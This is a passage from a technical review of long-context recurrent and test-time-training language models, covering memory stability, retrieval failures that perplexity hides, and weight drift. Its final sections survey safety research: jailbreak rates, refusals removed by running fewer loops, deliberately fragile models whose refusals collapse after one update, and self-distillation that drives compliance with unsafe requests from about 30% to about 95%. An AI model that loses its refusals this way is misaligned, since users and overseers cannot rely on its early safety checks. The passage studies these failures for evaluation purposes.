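The KDA model needed the clamp, and correcting only its attention did not improve perplexity. In the SLA model, correcting attention produced most of the improvement. In a close variant of that model, the norm of the recurrent state fell from 2.04 at 8,000 tokens to 1.62 at 32,000, so the recurrent memory had not grown out of range. Retrieval still failed until the researchers corrected the attention layers, so checking only the recurrent state would have missed the failure.

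In the KDA model, adding the attention correction to the clamp raised retrieval from 48.4% to 74.2% while perplexity stayed about the same. The two perplexity figures may come from different texts, but retrieval changed too much for perplexity to substitute for a retrieval test.

Recurrent layers can also retrieve over longer inputs than attention layers. In *Fixed State, Long Reach*, the attention model's retrieval collapsed at twice the training length, while the Mamba and hybrid models continued to retrieve at 8 to 16 times the training length. Mamba, the most durable model, had the highest validation loss at the training length (1.134, compared with 1.104 for attention and 1.102 for the hybrid), so a short test of prediction would have ranked it last.

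The same study measured speed and memory use at up to 256,000 tokens, but retrieval only up to 16,000. At 256,000 tokens, the Mamba model needed 7.5 gigabytes and the attention model needed 82. These measurements show that a very long run is feasible, but not that the model still works by the end of it.

### Updates that enlarge the memory

Slow decay can leave a memory filling for a long time, but the size it reaches is still limited. The erase step of Gated DeltaNet-2 can enlarge the memory without limit, and Zhang and colleagues calculate how much a single step can contribute. Let b be the erase gate, $a = b \odot k$ the reweighted key that the layer uses to read, μ the part of a along the original key, and γ the size of the part at right angles to it. One erase step can multiply the size of the state by at most

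$$g = \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\gamma^2}+\sqrt{(2-\mu)^2+\gamma^2}}{2}$$

For the key (1, 1)/√2 and a gate that passes only the first coordinate, μ and γ are both 0.5, so g is about 1.14. Uniform decay rules out growth at this step only if it keeps less than 87% of the old content, which corresponds to a horizon of about seven tokens, too short for the memory to be of much use. At longer horizons, stability depends on whether consecutive tokens enlarge the same directions.

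Texts that trigger an overflow may be rare. In the training failure that Zhang and colleagues replayed, the model reached step 2,058 before a text triggered the overflow. The weights changed during those steps, so the count does not measure how often such texts would occur for a fixed model. It does show that a design can process many long sequences before its weakness appears.

Attention layers did not clearly prevent failures. Among models pretrained on 64,000-token sequences, 2 of 4 hybrids and 1 of 4 purely recurrent models failed. In separate post-training runs, 3 of 4 hybrids and 1 of 4 purely recurrent models failed. All five post-training runs that followed successful pretraining finished, but those models had already been selected for not failing in pretraining.

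The effective rank, which fell towards one in the replayed run, is the ratio

$$\text{effective rank} = \frac{\lVert S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert S\rVert_2^2}$$

The rank is the sum of the state's squared entries divided by the squared strength of its strongest direction. A state with two equally strong directions has a rank of 2. If one becomes ten times as strong as the other, the rank falls to 1.01, even though the weaker content is still there.

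The stabilised layer, Stable GDN-2, makes the two directions of the erase step agree. It also adds a second write, limited by the decay rate, for channels where the gate would otherwise allow little writing. In purely recurrent models with 1.6 billion parameters, it raised the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens by 6.80 points over Gated DeltaNet-2. In hybrids, it raised average accuracy on nine ordinary tasks by 0.62 points.

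The RULER gain may come partly from the new write path rather than from stability. The test sequences are also only twice the training length. The growth limit of order √T allows the state to grow about fourfold between 64,000 tokens and a million, so longer runs may still reach states that did not occur at 128,000.

### Ten million tokens with flat perplexity

The longest runs are in *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026). Muir is a modified Gated DeltaNet-2 with up to 1.34 billion parameters. Gangavarapu and colleagues trained it on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then ran it on streams of 10 million. Perplexity did not drift upward, and memory stayed at 25 megabytes. They estimate that a comparable transformer would need 2.1 terabytes. The transformer they tested failed beyond 8,000 tokens, even with a method for extending its position encoding.

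Slow rows of the memory accumulate entries for longer than fast ones and, in these models, grow more than ten times as large. An ordinary read combines all rows, so the largest dominate the result. Muir gives each row a learned weight when it reads, which reduces the influence of the slow rows without clamping them or changing their contents.

In a simple model with independent inputs, the final size of a row grows with the square root of its horizon. A row with a horizon of 100,000 tokens eventually becomes about 32 times as large as one with a horizon of 100, but after 4,000 tokens it is only about 9 times as large. A layer that learned to combine the rows at 4,000 tokens would therefore give the longer-horizon row too much influence later in the run.

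Gangavarapu and colleagues report that a version of Muir whose row weights are fixed after training kept its passkey retrieval accuracy near 100% up to a million tokens, while Gated DeltaNet-2's accuracy collapsed beyond 4,000 to 8,000. Another version also adjusts the weights at each token, and they credit this with most of the gain in extracting facts from real text. The best version for passkey retrieval may therefore not be the best for other kinds of recall.

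These results are good evidence that a recurrent model can keep predicting ordinary text far beyond its training length. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can still use what it read long ago. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a fact from much earlier in the text, and the model's probability for that token drops from 90% to 0.01% when the fact is lost. The loss on that token rises by about 9.1, but the average loss rises by only 0.0009, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.01. Muir's advantage over Gated DeltaNet-2 in ordinary prediction is about twenty times as large as this change, so a complete failure of distant recall could easily go unnoticed in the average.

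Amirkhanyan and Cheng trained six hybrids with 12.5 billion parameters and four decay rates per head, changing only the random seed and the slice of training data. In three of the runs, a group of channels developed a horizon of more than 100,000 tokens. The retrieval columns give accuracy at 32,000 tokens with four or eight hidden items.

| Run | Very slow group | Perplexity at end of 8,000 tokens | At end of 32,000 | Four items | Eight items |
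|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 11.77 | 11.39 | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| 2 | No | 11.54 | 11.28 | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 3 | Yes | 11.31 | 11.22 | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| 4 | No | 11.59 | 11.28 | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| 5 | Yes | 11.57 | 11.75 | 25.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | Yes | 11.61 | 11.63 | 36.3% | 19.5% |

Run 3 had the lowest perplexity at both lengths, and its perplexity fell as the text got longer, but it retrieved far less than the runs without a very slow group. Position-wise perplexity would have raised some concern about run 5, but hardly any about run 6 and none about run 3.

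Gated DeltaNet-2 showed a similar contrast in the hybrid models. After training on 15 billion tokens, it had the best perplexity at 8,000 tokens of the designs compared. Its perplexity at the end of the text rose only from 11.44 at 8,000 tokens to 11.86 at 32,000, but it scored 19.3% on retrieval with eight items, compared with 58.0% for SLA. So Gated DeltaNet-2 can lose most of its retrieval ability while still predicting ordinary text nearly as well.

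### How much a few long streams cover

A stream of 10 million tokens supplies far fewer independent samples of memory states than predictions, because states in the same stream can share content. Two states three horizons apart still share about 5% of their older content. For a channel with a horizon of 1,000 tokens, the stream supplies more than 3,000 samples at that spacing. For a horizon of a million tokens, it supplies about three, so three such streams would supply about ten. If one such sample in twenty led to a failure, ten samples would include no failures about 60% of the time.

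This calculation is still generous because it treats the streams as a fair sample of what the model will process in use. Joining documents of one kind does not make a stream more varied, and the stream may contain few facts that the model must retain for long. Stable perplexity would then show that the model handles the memory states those documents produce late in a stream, but other states reached after equally long input would remain untested.

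Zhang and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because their stability proof requires the two directions of the erase step to agree, and Muir, like Gated DeltaNet-2, keeps separate erase gates for the channels. Muir's smooth streams are evidence that dangerous sequences of updates did not occur in those texts, but such sequences could still occur in others.

### What needle tests leave out

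Needle tests, such as passkey retrieval, detect failures that perplexity misses, but their results depend heavily on how the test is set up. In all six runs in the table, accuracy was 4 to 17 points lower with eight items than with four in text of the same length. A score from the four-item test would therefore overstate how well the model recalls facts from text that contains many of them. A single passkey in repetitive filler is easier still, so Muir's near-perfect score at a million tokens does not show how many facts it could keep over that distance.

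Needle tests can also rank models differently from questions about real passages. With attention corrected in both, Amirkhanyan and Cheng's largest SLA model beat the clamped KDA model on retrieval with eight items, 83.2% to 74.2%. The KDA model scored higher on HotpotQA at 64,000 tokens, 86.5% to 79.1%, and on SQuAD, which asks about single passages, 90.6% to 75.6%. Each model comes from a single training run, so these results don't justify preferring one design.

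Developers' reports rarely allow such comparisons. Yandex reports scores for AliceAI-Foundation only up to about half the length of its longest training sequences. NVIDIA does report RULER scores for Nemotron 3 Nano beyond its training length. The Nemotron scores fell by about 4 points with each doubling of input length between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens and by 11.8 points with the next doubling, so the decline began within the training length and became steeper beyond it.

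The table below lists the main long-run results for released models and for the research models discussed here.

| Model | Training length | Longest test | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B, instruction-tuned | Includes long-context training | 16,000 | Horizons; perplexity | 12.1% of channels above 8,000 tokens; clamp lowers perplexity from 9.50 to 9.24 |
| KDA hybrid, 12.5B | 8,192 | 64,000 | HotpotQA with four options | 50.3% unclamped; 75.4% clamped during training |
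| KDA hybrid, 63.1B | 8,192 | 64,000 | Perplexity at the end of 32,000 tokens | 353 unclamped; 7.7 clamped |
| SLA hybrid, 63.1B | 8,192 | 64,000 | Retrieval of eight items at 32,000 tokens | 18.6%; 84.4% after correcting attention |
| Stable GDN-2, 1.6B, recurrent | 64,000 | 128,000 | RULER | 6.80 points above Gated DeltaNet-2 |
| Muir, 1.34B | 4,000 | 10 million | Perplexity | No upward drift |
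| Muir, 1.34B, fixed row weights | 4,000 | 1 million | Passkey retrieval | Near 100% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, Muir's baseline | 4,000 | 1 million | Passkey retrieval | Collapse beyond 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, base | 512,000 | 1 million | RULER | 74.5 at 128,000; 54.2 at 1 million |
| Mamba block-diffusion model, 3B | 1,024 | 16,000 | Retrieval | Continues to 8 to 16 times the training length |
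| Attention block-diffusion model, 3B | 1,024 | 16,000 | Retrieval | Collapse at twice the training length |

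## Models that keep their memory in weights

The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 update a matrix by a fixed formula. Test-time training replaces that matrix with a small neural network and trains it on the text as the model reads. Each chunk of text updates the network's weights, which serve as the memory, by one training step, so a long run involves many training steps that nobody supervises.

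### From a chunk of text to changed weights

Suppose the layer receives a chunk of b tokens. Its slow weights turn each token into a key, a value and a query. The layer runs every key through the small network g and measures how far the output is from the matching value. It then takes one gradient step to reduce this error, and answers the queries with the changed weights:

$$W_{c+1} = W_c - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_W\, \tfrac12\lVert g(k_i; W_c) - v_i\rVert^2, \qquad z_i = g(q_i; W_{c+1})$$

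If the network is a single matrix S, the update becomes

$$S_{c+1} = S_c + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{b} k_i\left(v_i - S_c^\top k_i\right)^\top$$

With one token per chunk, the layer's update is the delta rule. With more, the layer measures every error against the memory as it was before the chunk, so the update for each token does not account for the others in the chunk. For example, if an empty memory with a step size of 1 stores the values 1 and 4 under the same unit-length key, it ends at 4 when the layer processes the tokens one at a time. If both tokens are in one chunk, it ends at 5 when the layer adds the gradients, as under plain accumulation, and at 2.5 when the layer averages them. The text and the loss function are the same in all three cases, so a test with one chunk size does not cover the states that another chunk size produces.

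### Why a network need not settle

Under the delta rule with a step size between 0 and 1 and keys of length one, two copies of a memory that read the same text never move further apart. Networks with several layers have no such guarantee, even when they are tiny. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might return abk for a key k. If one copy starts at a = b = 0.1 and another at a = b = −0.1, and both are trained with small steps to return 1 for the key 1, the first moves to (1, 1) and the second to (−1, −1). The distance between their weights grows tenfold, from 0.28 to 2.83, although both copies give the same answers throughout.

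Two memory states can also give the same answer but differ in stability. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both return 1. If the next value differs slightly from 1, a gradient step multiplies the remaining error by about $1 - \eta(a^2+b^2)$. With η = 0.2, the error shrinks to 60% in the first state. In the second, the step overshoots, and the error changes sign and more than doubles. A tester who only asked questions, without updating the weights, would not find this difference.

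A limit on the size of the memory does not solve the problem either. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, constructs a memory that keeps receiving two contradictory pieces of evidence, +1 and −1, and gives more weight to whichever agrees with its present content d. Each write changes d to

$$\tfrac12 d + \tfrac12\tanh(2d)$$

The memory stays bounded but ends near +0.957 or −0.957, depending on which side of zero it starts. This example is invented, and real layers may behave better, but it shows that the argument that decay makes memory settle does not extend to updates that depend nonlinearly on the current memory.

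### Training the starting weights for later updates

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses next-token prediction as the loss, instead of a loss based on keys and values. Its method, TTT-E2E, starts from a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on its prediction loss for those tokens.

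The step changes only the MLP layers (the feed-forward part of a transformer block) in the last quarter of the blocks. The attention, normalization and embedding layers stay fixed because updating them made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that never changes, to preserve knowledge gained in pretraining. Chunks shorter than 1,000 tokens made the method less stable, and longer ones raised the loss.

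Older methods trained a model in the ordinary way and began updating it only in use. In a toy model without attention, that worked only slightly better than having no memory. TTT-E2E also runs the updates during training. It adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to lower the average loss along the whole path:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac1T \sum_{i=1}^{T/b}\; \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

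The toy model then came close to full attention. But this training fits the starting weights to a limited number of updates, about 8 in pretraining at 8,000 tokens and about 128 in fine-tuning at 128,000 tokens.

Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each length and evaluated its loss at that length. At 128,000 tokens, their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted better than full attention at every position, while hybrids of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet with the same attention window fell behind. Most of the advantage over full attention came from early tokens, including the first 1,000, before any update to the model's weights, and the gap was small by the end of the text.

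These results are good within the trained length, but there are no loss results for longer texts. A million-token text would require about 1,000 updates, and the update rule has no decay to make earlier changes fade.

Passkey retrieval shows how little the changed weights help with exact recall. The table gives accuracy for the models fine-tuned at 128,000 tokens.

| Text length | Share of text inside the attention window | Window attention alone | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
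|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as the passkey was within the window. Its updated weights improved prediction but gave almost no help in recalling the passkey.

The model also trains on what it writes. Tandon and colleagues gave it 8,000 tokens of a book and let it write 8,000 more, enough for about eight updates on its own output. A separate language model predicted this text better than it predicted text from the full-attention model, and the researchers judged about 20 samples reasonable. However, the text may be predictable because it is bland, and eight updates are few compared with the number a long-running agent would make.

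Each text starts again from $W_0$. Tandon and colleagues left short documents out of pretraining so that they would not have to reset the weights in the middle of a training sequence. A deployment that skipped the reset would therefore start its second document from weights that were never a starting point in training. Skipping the reset could help, because in a robotics study they cite, a controller improved much more when its adapted weights carried over.

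### Titans and in-place updates

Titans, a 2024 design by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, combines attention for recent text with a neural memory that learns during use. Tandon and colleagues group it with layers that learn values from keys. They tested another layer from that group, which found the passkey in 128,000-token texts 1% of the time, less often than window attention alone. This is weak evidence about Titans because its memory is designed differently. Wu describes the state of such layers as cleared at the end of each sequence, so nothing carries over from one document to the next.

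In-place test-time training needs no new layer. It takes the last matrix of an existing MLP block, which turns the block's inner activations z into its output, and treats it as fast weights. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, give the update after each chunk as

$$W_{c+1} = W_c + \eta \sum_{i \in \text{chunk } c} \hat v_i z_i^\top$$

The target $\hat v$ carries information about upcoming tokens. The current weights do not appear in the sum, so the layer neither corrects errors nor lets old entries fade. For given activations, the updates simply add up, with no final level at which the memory settles. In a model with several such layers, the activations also depend on the updated weights in the layers below, so the sum can change in complicated ways. The weights return to the original matrix at the start of each new input.

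The method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6% on LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long chat histories. Wu and colleagues then used the benchmark's labels to find the chunks that contained the answers. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when they strengthened the writes for those chunks alone. Strengthening the writes for the other chunks instead lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 29.6%. Irrelevant text therefore harms a weight memory too, much as extra entries harm an overfull matrix.

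Select-TTT, from October 2026, estimates relevance without labels. It checks how much probability the model's internal state in each chunk assigns to the words of the user's question. With $s_c$ as the resulting loss for chunk c, and n chunks in total, it multiplies the step size by

$$\lambda_c = n\,\frac{e^{-s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

up to a maximum. The temperature τ sets how sharply the multipliers differ. If one of four chunks receives 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the multipliers are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. This improved accuracy on two benchmarks with two base models.

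Coverage is also harder to define because the same chat history now produces different weights for each question, and each chunk's write depends on the scores of all the other chunks. A set of test histories would therefore need to include a realistic range of questions.

### Memories built from the model's own words

An ordinary test of prediction feeds the model correct text at every step, while a deployed model reads what it has written. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, measured how far this moves the memory. They let a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet write a response and recorded its memory after each token. They then recorded the memory as the model read the reference response and averaged the distance between the two over the L layers:

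$$D_t = \frac1L \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\lVert S_{l,t}^{\text{written}} - S_{l,t}^{\text{reference}} \right\rVert_F$$

Their training method, REFINE, is meant to reduce this distance. It picks positions where the model is uncertain, has the model generate five tokens, and rewards it if its internal representations resemble those for the true continuation. On every task they measured, the distance was smaller after REFINE than after ordinary further training. With eight such positions per training sequence, the distance averaged 8.3 on meeting summaries. With two positions, it was 8.6, and the model's average LongBench score fell from 17.0 to 16.3.

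The distance is a rough measure of harm, because a correct summary in different words also changes the memory and the raw distance is not scaled by the memory's size. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from REFINE itself, because each of its training steps took 11 times as long as an ordinary step for DeltaNet. With slightly more computing time than REFINE, ordinary training scored 16.8 on LongBench, almost as high as REFINE. The experiment shows that the two paths separate, but its inputs were at most about 16,000 tokens long, so it gives little idea of how far apart the paths would be after a day of work.

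### 35,000 writes without a reset

Delta N-gram keeps its memory permanently. It provides the kind of long record that the gradient-based methods lack, although its own writes are not gradient steps. The underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a large table of vectors. Wu leaves this table unchanged and stores what the model reads in a separate patch, which the model adds to the table. Clearing the patch restores the original model.

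A small network, the writer, proposes a target $\bar v_j$ for each row j and a strength $w_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j \leftarrow (1-w_j)\,\Delta_j + w_j \bar v_j$$

The patch for a row therefore cannot be larger than the largest target. Wu tested two writers. The plain writer processes new text with only the original table, while the delta writer uses the current memory, so its earlier writes influence later ones.

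Both writers trained on documents of at most 32 blocks. Wu then had each make 35,000 writes in a row, over a thousand times as many, without clearing the memory. The text was 5,000 word-inflection examples in each of seven languages. The accuracy columns give correct answers out of 64 before a language's examples, right after them, and at the end of the chain. The last column gives the relative change in the model's final internal representation of that language's prompts from the end of the language's examples to the end of the chain.

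| Language | Plain writer | Delta writer | Later drift, plain writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami | 10, 7, 6 | 10, 7, 7 | 23.3% |
| Navajo | 6, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 21.3% |
| Armenian | 33, 28, 29 | 32, 32, 32 | 12.4% |
| Gulf Arabic | 5, 2, 2 | 6, 2, 2 | 11.2% |
| Albanian | 24, 27, 25 | 27, 27, 26 | 19.9% |
| Macedonian | 29, 27, 28 | 26, 27, 26 | 19.2% |
| Amharic (last) | 31, 30 | 31, 30 | – |

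Neither writer broke down, and later writes hardly changed accuracy. But this long-run stability means little, because the model had learned almost nothing that it could lose. Writing the examples lowered the plain writer's number of correct answers by 12, and at the end it could reproduce only 23% of the examples it had stored. In Wu's earlier work, gradient updates to the same table reached 255 correct answers out of 448 at the end, compared with 125 for the plain writer. The gradient updates also lost more to later tasks, at 7.3 percentage points compared with 0.3.

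A smaller prototype did learn facts, but its recall fell as the number of writes grew. After two writes it still answered all 16 questions about the first fact, so a test that stopped there would have suggested perfect retention. After four writes it answered 60 of 64 questions. In chains of sixteen writes, it answered 46 of 64 questions immediately after the relevant write but only 19 at the end of the chain.

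The memory also affected unrelated inputs, and the size of the effect varied over the run. On mathematics problems, the plain writer's memory changed the representation at layer 2, just after the table enters the model, by 198% after the first language, 153% after the fourth and 188% after the seventh. For the delta writer, the figures were 182%, 95% and 176%. Measurements taken only after the first and last languages would have missed the drop in between.

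Wu traced most of the change to eight rows for a colon followed by a line break, which occurs in every training example and at the end of every mathematics prompt. The patches for these rows grew to 4 to 12 times the size of the original entries. Setting these patches to zero removed over 98% of the change at layer 2, but it also removed a small improvement in predicting the answers, so the large drift did not harm those predictions.

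### Two machines, two memories

Wu ran each chain once on each of two hardware and software set-ups. The same rows changed the same number of times, but small numerical differences in processing the text led to different memories, with final patches that differed by 6.3% for the plain writer and 4.2% for the delta writer.

This can happen in two ways. When the writer processed text through its own memory, pairs of runs that began between 0.000001% and 1% apart were 1.7% to 5.3% apart within two to four writes, and stayed in that range for up to 15 writes. Wu suspects that a tiny change can send a token to different experts, the specialised subnetworks this model chooses among. With the plain writer's way of processing text, small differences in the memory shrank instead. The plain writer's larger gap between machines therefore probably comes from differences in how the machines processed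 the text at each write. Just grouping the same text into different batches changed the writer's inputs by a median of 7.6%.

A sequence of memory states that passed a test may therefore not recur, even if the deployed model reads exactly the same text. To deploy the tested memory, a developer has to copy the saved state instead of replaying the text. Regular snapshots would also let a developer recover the memory that produced a failure, which a log of the conversation may not recreate.

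The difference may not affect behaviour. In shorter runs, a 1% change to the memory affected later predictions no more than ordinary numerical noise did. But Wu measured accuracy on one machine and drift on the other, so the chain does not show whether the model would answer similarly with either final memory. Before relying on a test, a developer would want similar results from several memories that differ by as much as these do.

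### Tying the weights to an anchor

One remedy is to pull the fast weights back towards a reference point after each update. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, do this in a model that reconstructs scenes from video. If θ′ is the result of the gradient step and θ* the anchor, the corrected weights are

$$\theta_{c+1} = \theta'_c - \lambda F_c \odot (\theta'_c - \theta^*_c)$$

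The importance F is larger for weights that recent updates have changed a lot, and λ sets the overall strength of the correction. For example, if a weight with an anchor of 1 has moved to 3, and λF is 0.25, the correction brings it back to 2.5.

A fixed anchor works much like decay. If λF stays at 0.1 and each chunk pushes a weight by the same amount u, the weight settles 9u from its anchor. The effect of a single push fades to 37% after about 9.5 chunks. If the anchor instead follows a moving average of the weight that keeps 90% of its old value at each chunk, the weight keeps moving by about 0.47u per chunk. Ma and colleagues also normalize the weights, which limits their size, but their direction can still drift.

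They compared the options on models that read each scene in four chunks of 2,048 tokens. PSNR measures image quality in decibels, and an increase of 3 decibels means the squared error is about half as large.

| Anchor | Training error (× 1,000) | PSNR on test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 26.9 |
| Reset to the current weights at each chunk | 1.71 | 27.0 |
| Moving average of past weights | 2.28 to 2.36 | 29.8 to 30.0 |
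| Fixed at the starting weights | 3.00 | 28.3 |

The moving average raised training error by 12% to 16% but still gave the best results on new scenes. The fixed anchor more strongly guarantees that the weights stay near their starting values, but it raised training error by 47%, so it limited learning much more. Ma and colleagues think that without an anchor the model overfits to shortcuts such as copying from neighbouring frames.

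One version of the new model reads the scene back out the same way as tttLRM, another reconstruction model that stores a scene in fast weights. That version scored 23.6 decibels on static scenes, compared with 25.1 for tttLRM. The two used different image resolutions, which affect the score, so the comparison does not isolate how much an anchor lowers it.

The number of updates also affected the score. A model trained on scenes in a single chunk scored 22.0 when tested on scenes of the same length split into four chunks, while a similar model tested on a single chunk scored 27.0. Part of the drop may come from the anchor, which has almost no effect with a single chunk, so its effect was also new to the model.

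All this evidence comes from 3D and 4D reconstruction, and the longest path in this comparison has four updates. The risk from running a number of updates not seen in training probably applies to language too, because some language models use the same kind of layer. The benefit of a moving average is less certain to carry over. Pictures of one scene mostly agree, but a later passage of text may cancel an earlier one, and an average of past weights would then preserve the outdated fact.

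Wu's experiments offer some evidence from language. In one version of Delta N-gram, the patch shrinks by 1% per block, which pulls the table back towards its pretrained values. This version helped slightly more than the permanent memory in predicting text about recently stored news, but the difference was no longer clear after 16 unrelated articles. In the prototype, the model set its own rate of decay and ended up keeping less than 40% of the patch at each block. The memory then held little beyond the latest block, and the benefit carried from one article to the next fell by about half.

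## Whether safety results at the start hold later in a run

Almost all of these long-run results concern prediction or recall. A developer also needs to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request at the start of a run will still refuse it half a million tokens later, and whether it will still answer honestly and follow its instructions. No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving a recurrent model, a hybrid or a model with test-time training the same safety questions at later and later points in a run.

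Results on recall are not enough to show whether safe behaviour lasts through a long run, because the run could weaken it in two ways. First, a recurrent layer can access a rule from the developer's opening instructions later in the run only through its state, so the rule can fade like anything else stored there. In a channel with a retention horizon of 10,000 tokens, less than 1% of the rule's contribution is left after 50,000 tokens. Second, although a general tendency to refuse is stored in the slow weights and cannot fade, the layers that produce the refusal also read the state, and they may respond badly to a state that safety training never included.

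### The closest tests in recurrent models

*Safin-1* (2026), from the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closest to testing whether safety results at the start hold later in a run. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 hybrids, which combine recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers with full-attention layers. In 16 of the recurrent layers, Safin-1 saves a copy of the state every 512 tokens, and later tokens can read those copies as well as the current state. The team then froze the model and trained one extra set of states, the Safety State, which stays available throughout every run.

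The training data deliberately covered several depths, with each of 1,915 conversations, about half of them containing harmful requests, appearing after 0, 512 and 2,048 tokens of harmless dialogue. The average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell from 6.65% to 3.84% in the 4-billion-parameter version and from 5.89% to 2.81% in the 35-billion-parameter version. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 8.6% to 9.0% and from 17.6% to 19.6% respectively. But the team gives one figure per benchmark, with no breakdown by depth, so the results do not show whether the varied training helped the models keep refusing harmful requests later in a run. Putting the same three lengths of dialogue before the test questions would have shown this for the first 2,048 tokens.

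Position in a run matters especially for this design because a router scores the Safety State alongside all the saved copies, and each token reads only the few that score highest. The number of saved copies grows from 4 after 2,048 tokens to 256 after 131,072, so the Safety State competes with far more copies late in a run than it did in training.

Two studies from October 2026 measured safety at several depths, where depth means the number of times a looped model runs the same layers for each token. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) found that lowering the number of loops removed refusals before it removed general ability. Safety training at randomly chosen numbers of loops made refusals more robust when the model ran fewer loops, without reducing accuracy at the full number. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) found that the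 rate at which safety-trained models refused harmless requests also varied substantially with the number of loops. Neither result is evidence about memory in long texts. However, the first paper recommends reporting safety as a curve over depth, and the same format would suit safety measured after different numbers of tokens.

### What a test can establish before an update

In a model with test-time training, part of the model itself changes between an early question and a late one. Whether early answers can guarantee later ones is the subject of a theorem by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They start from a set O of questions paired with answers that the model must never give. A model f with weights θ passes if

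$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every pair } (x,y) \text{ in } O$$

One gradient step on some data V changes the weights to $\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; V)$. The model is robust if it still passes after that step, whatever the step size α. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, passing before the step does not imply robustness for any nonempty O and V. No black-box test, which examines only the model's answers, can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions. They also prove that the number of forbidden answers that appear only after the update can grow in proportion to the model's number of hidden parameters. The basic reason is that different weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to training, as the two-weight network did with weights of (1, 1) and (4, ¼).

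The theorem shows only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training often produces them, and their measurements suggest that it does not, at least for a single update. They gave unmodified versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B one update on each of four sets of ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. Llama's share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 97.5% before the update and between 97.3% and 98.7% after it. Mistral's fell from 85.2% to between 78.6% and 85.1%. On two other safety tests, neither model lost more than 3 points. Accuracy on trivia and search questions, their measure of honesty, rose or fell by less than 4 points. These results are reassuring about one update, but a model that updates every 1,000 tokens makes about a thousand updates in a million-token run.

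The researchers also made fragile versions on purpose, and how an update affected these models depended heavily on what it contained. The fragile Llama's safe responses on AdvBench fell from 95% to 9% after one update on general instructions, but only to 92% after an update on mathematics problems. A tester who tried only mathematics would have missed the weakness.

It may seem that the theorem rules out any useful safety test of a model that learns in use. It does not, as long as the slow weights and the update rule stay fixed, as they do in the models that *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes. The state and the answer to a question q are then functions of the input history:

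$$S_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad \text{answer} = G(q, S_t)$$

A tester who questions only fresh models measures $G(q, S_0)$, and by the theorem, those answers guarantee nothing about the answers after an update. To observe the effects of updates, the tester can supply a long history before asking the question and so measure $G(q, S_t)$ directly.

A tester cannot try every history, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Testing a sample of histories can show roughly how often a model fails on similar histories, but it cannot prove that no history causes a failure. This limit applies to any language model, not only recurrent ones.

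The argument also depends on knowing the whole history. If a memory is never cleared, as in Delta N-gram, its history includes all the text processed since it was created, perhaps from many users. If the developer retrains the slow weights, F and G both change, and earlier results may no longer apply. Small numerical differences between machines can also produce different states from the same text.

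Some evidence suggests that updates during use can affect refusals. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that adapting on unmanipulated prompts weakened refusals in several smaller models but hardly weakened them in the larger ones. The weights returned to their starting values after each answer, so this was not a test of long runs.

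### Repeated training on a model's own answers

The effect of many updates is clearer when a developer keeps training the slow weights on a model's own output. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a method that uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is given a request and an extra remark, while the student is given only the request. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

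The main runs used 20 harmful requests, so the training data was not entirely benign. But the original models refused or safely answered all 20, and the added remark was harmless. The researchers then measured the compliance of two 14-billion-parameter models on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests.

| Training condition | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|
| Harmless remark, teacher updated at every step | Phi-4: 26% to 94%; Qwen3: 31% to 97% |
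| Feedback from a simulated user who accepted refusals | Qwen3: 31% to as much as 64% |
| Remark telling the model not to help | Lower or about the same |
| Harmless remark, teacher frozen as the original model | No rise |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the original safe answers | Slightly lower |
| Randomly chosen harmless requests | No rise |
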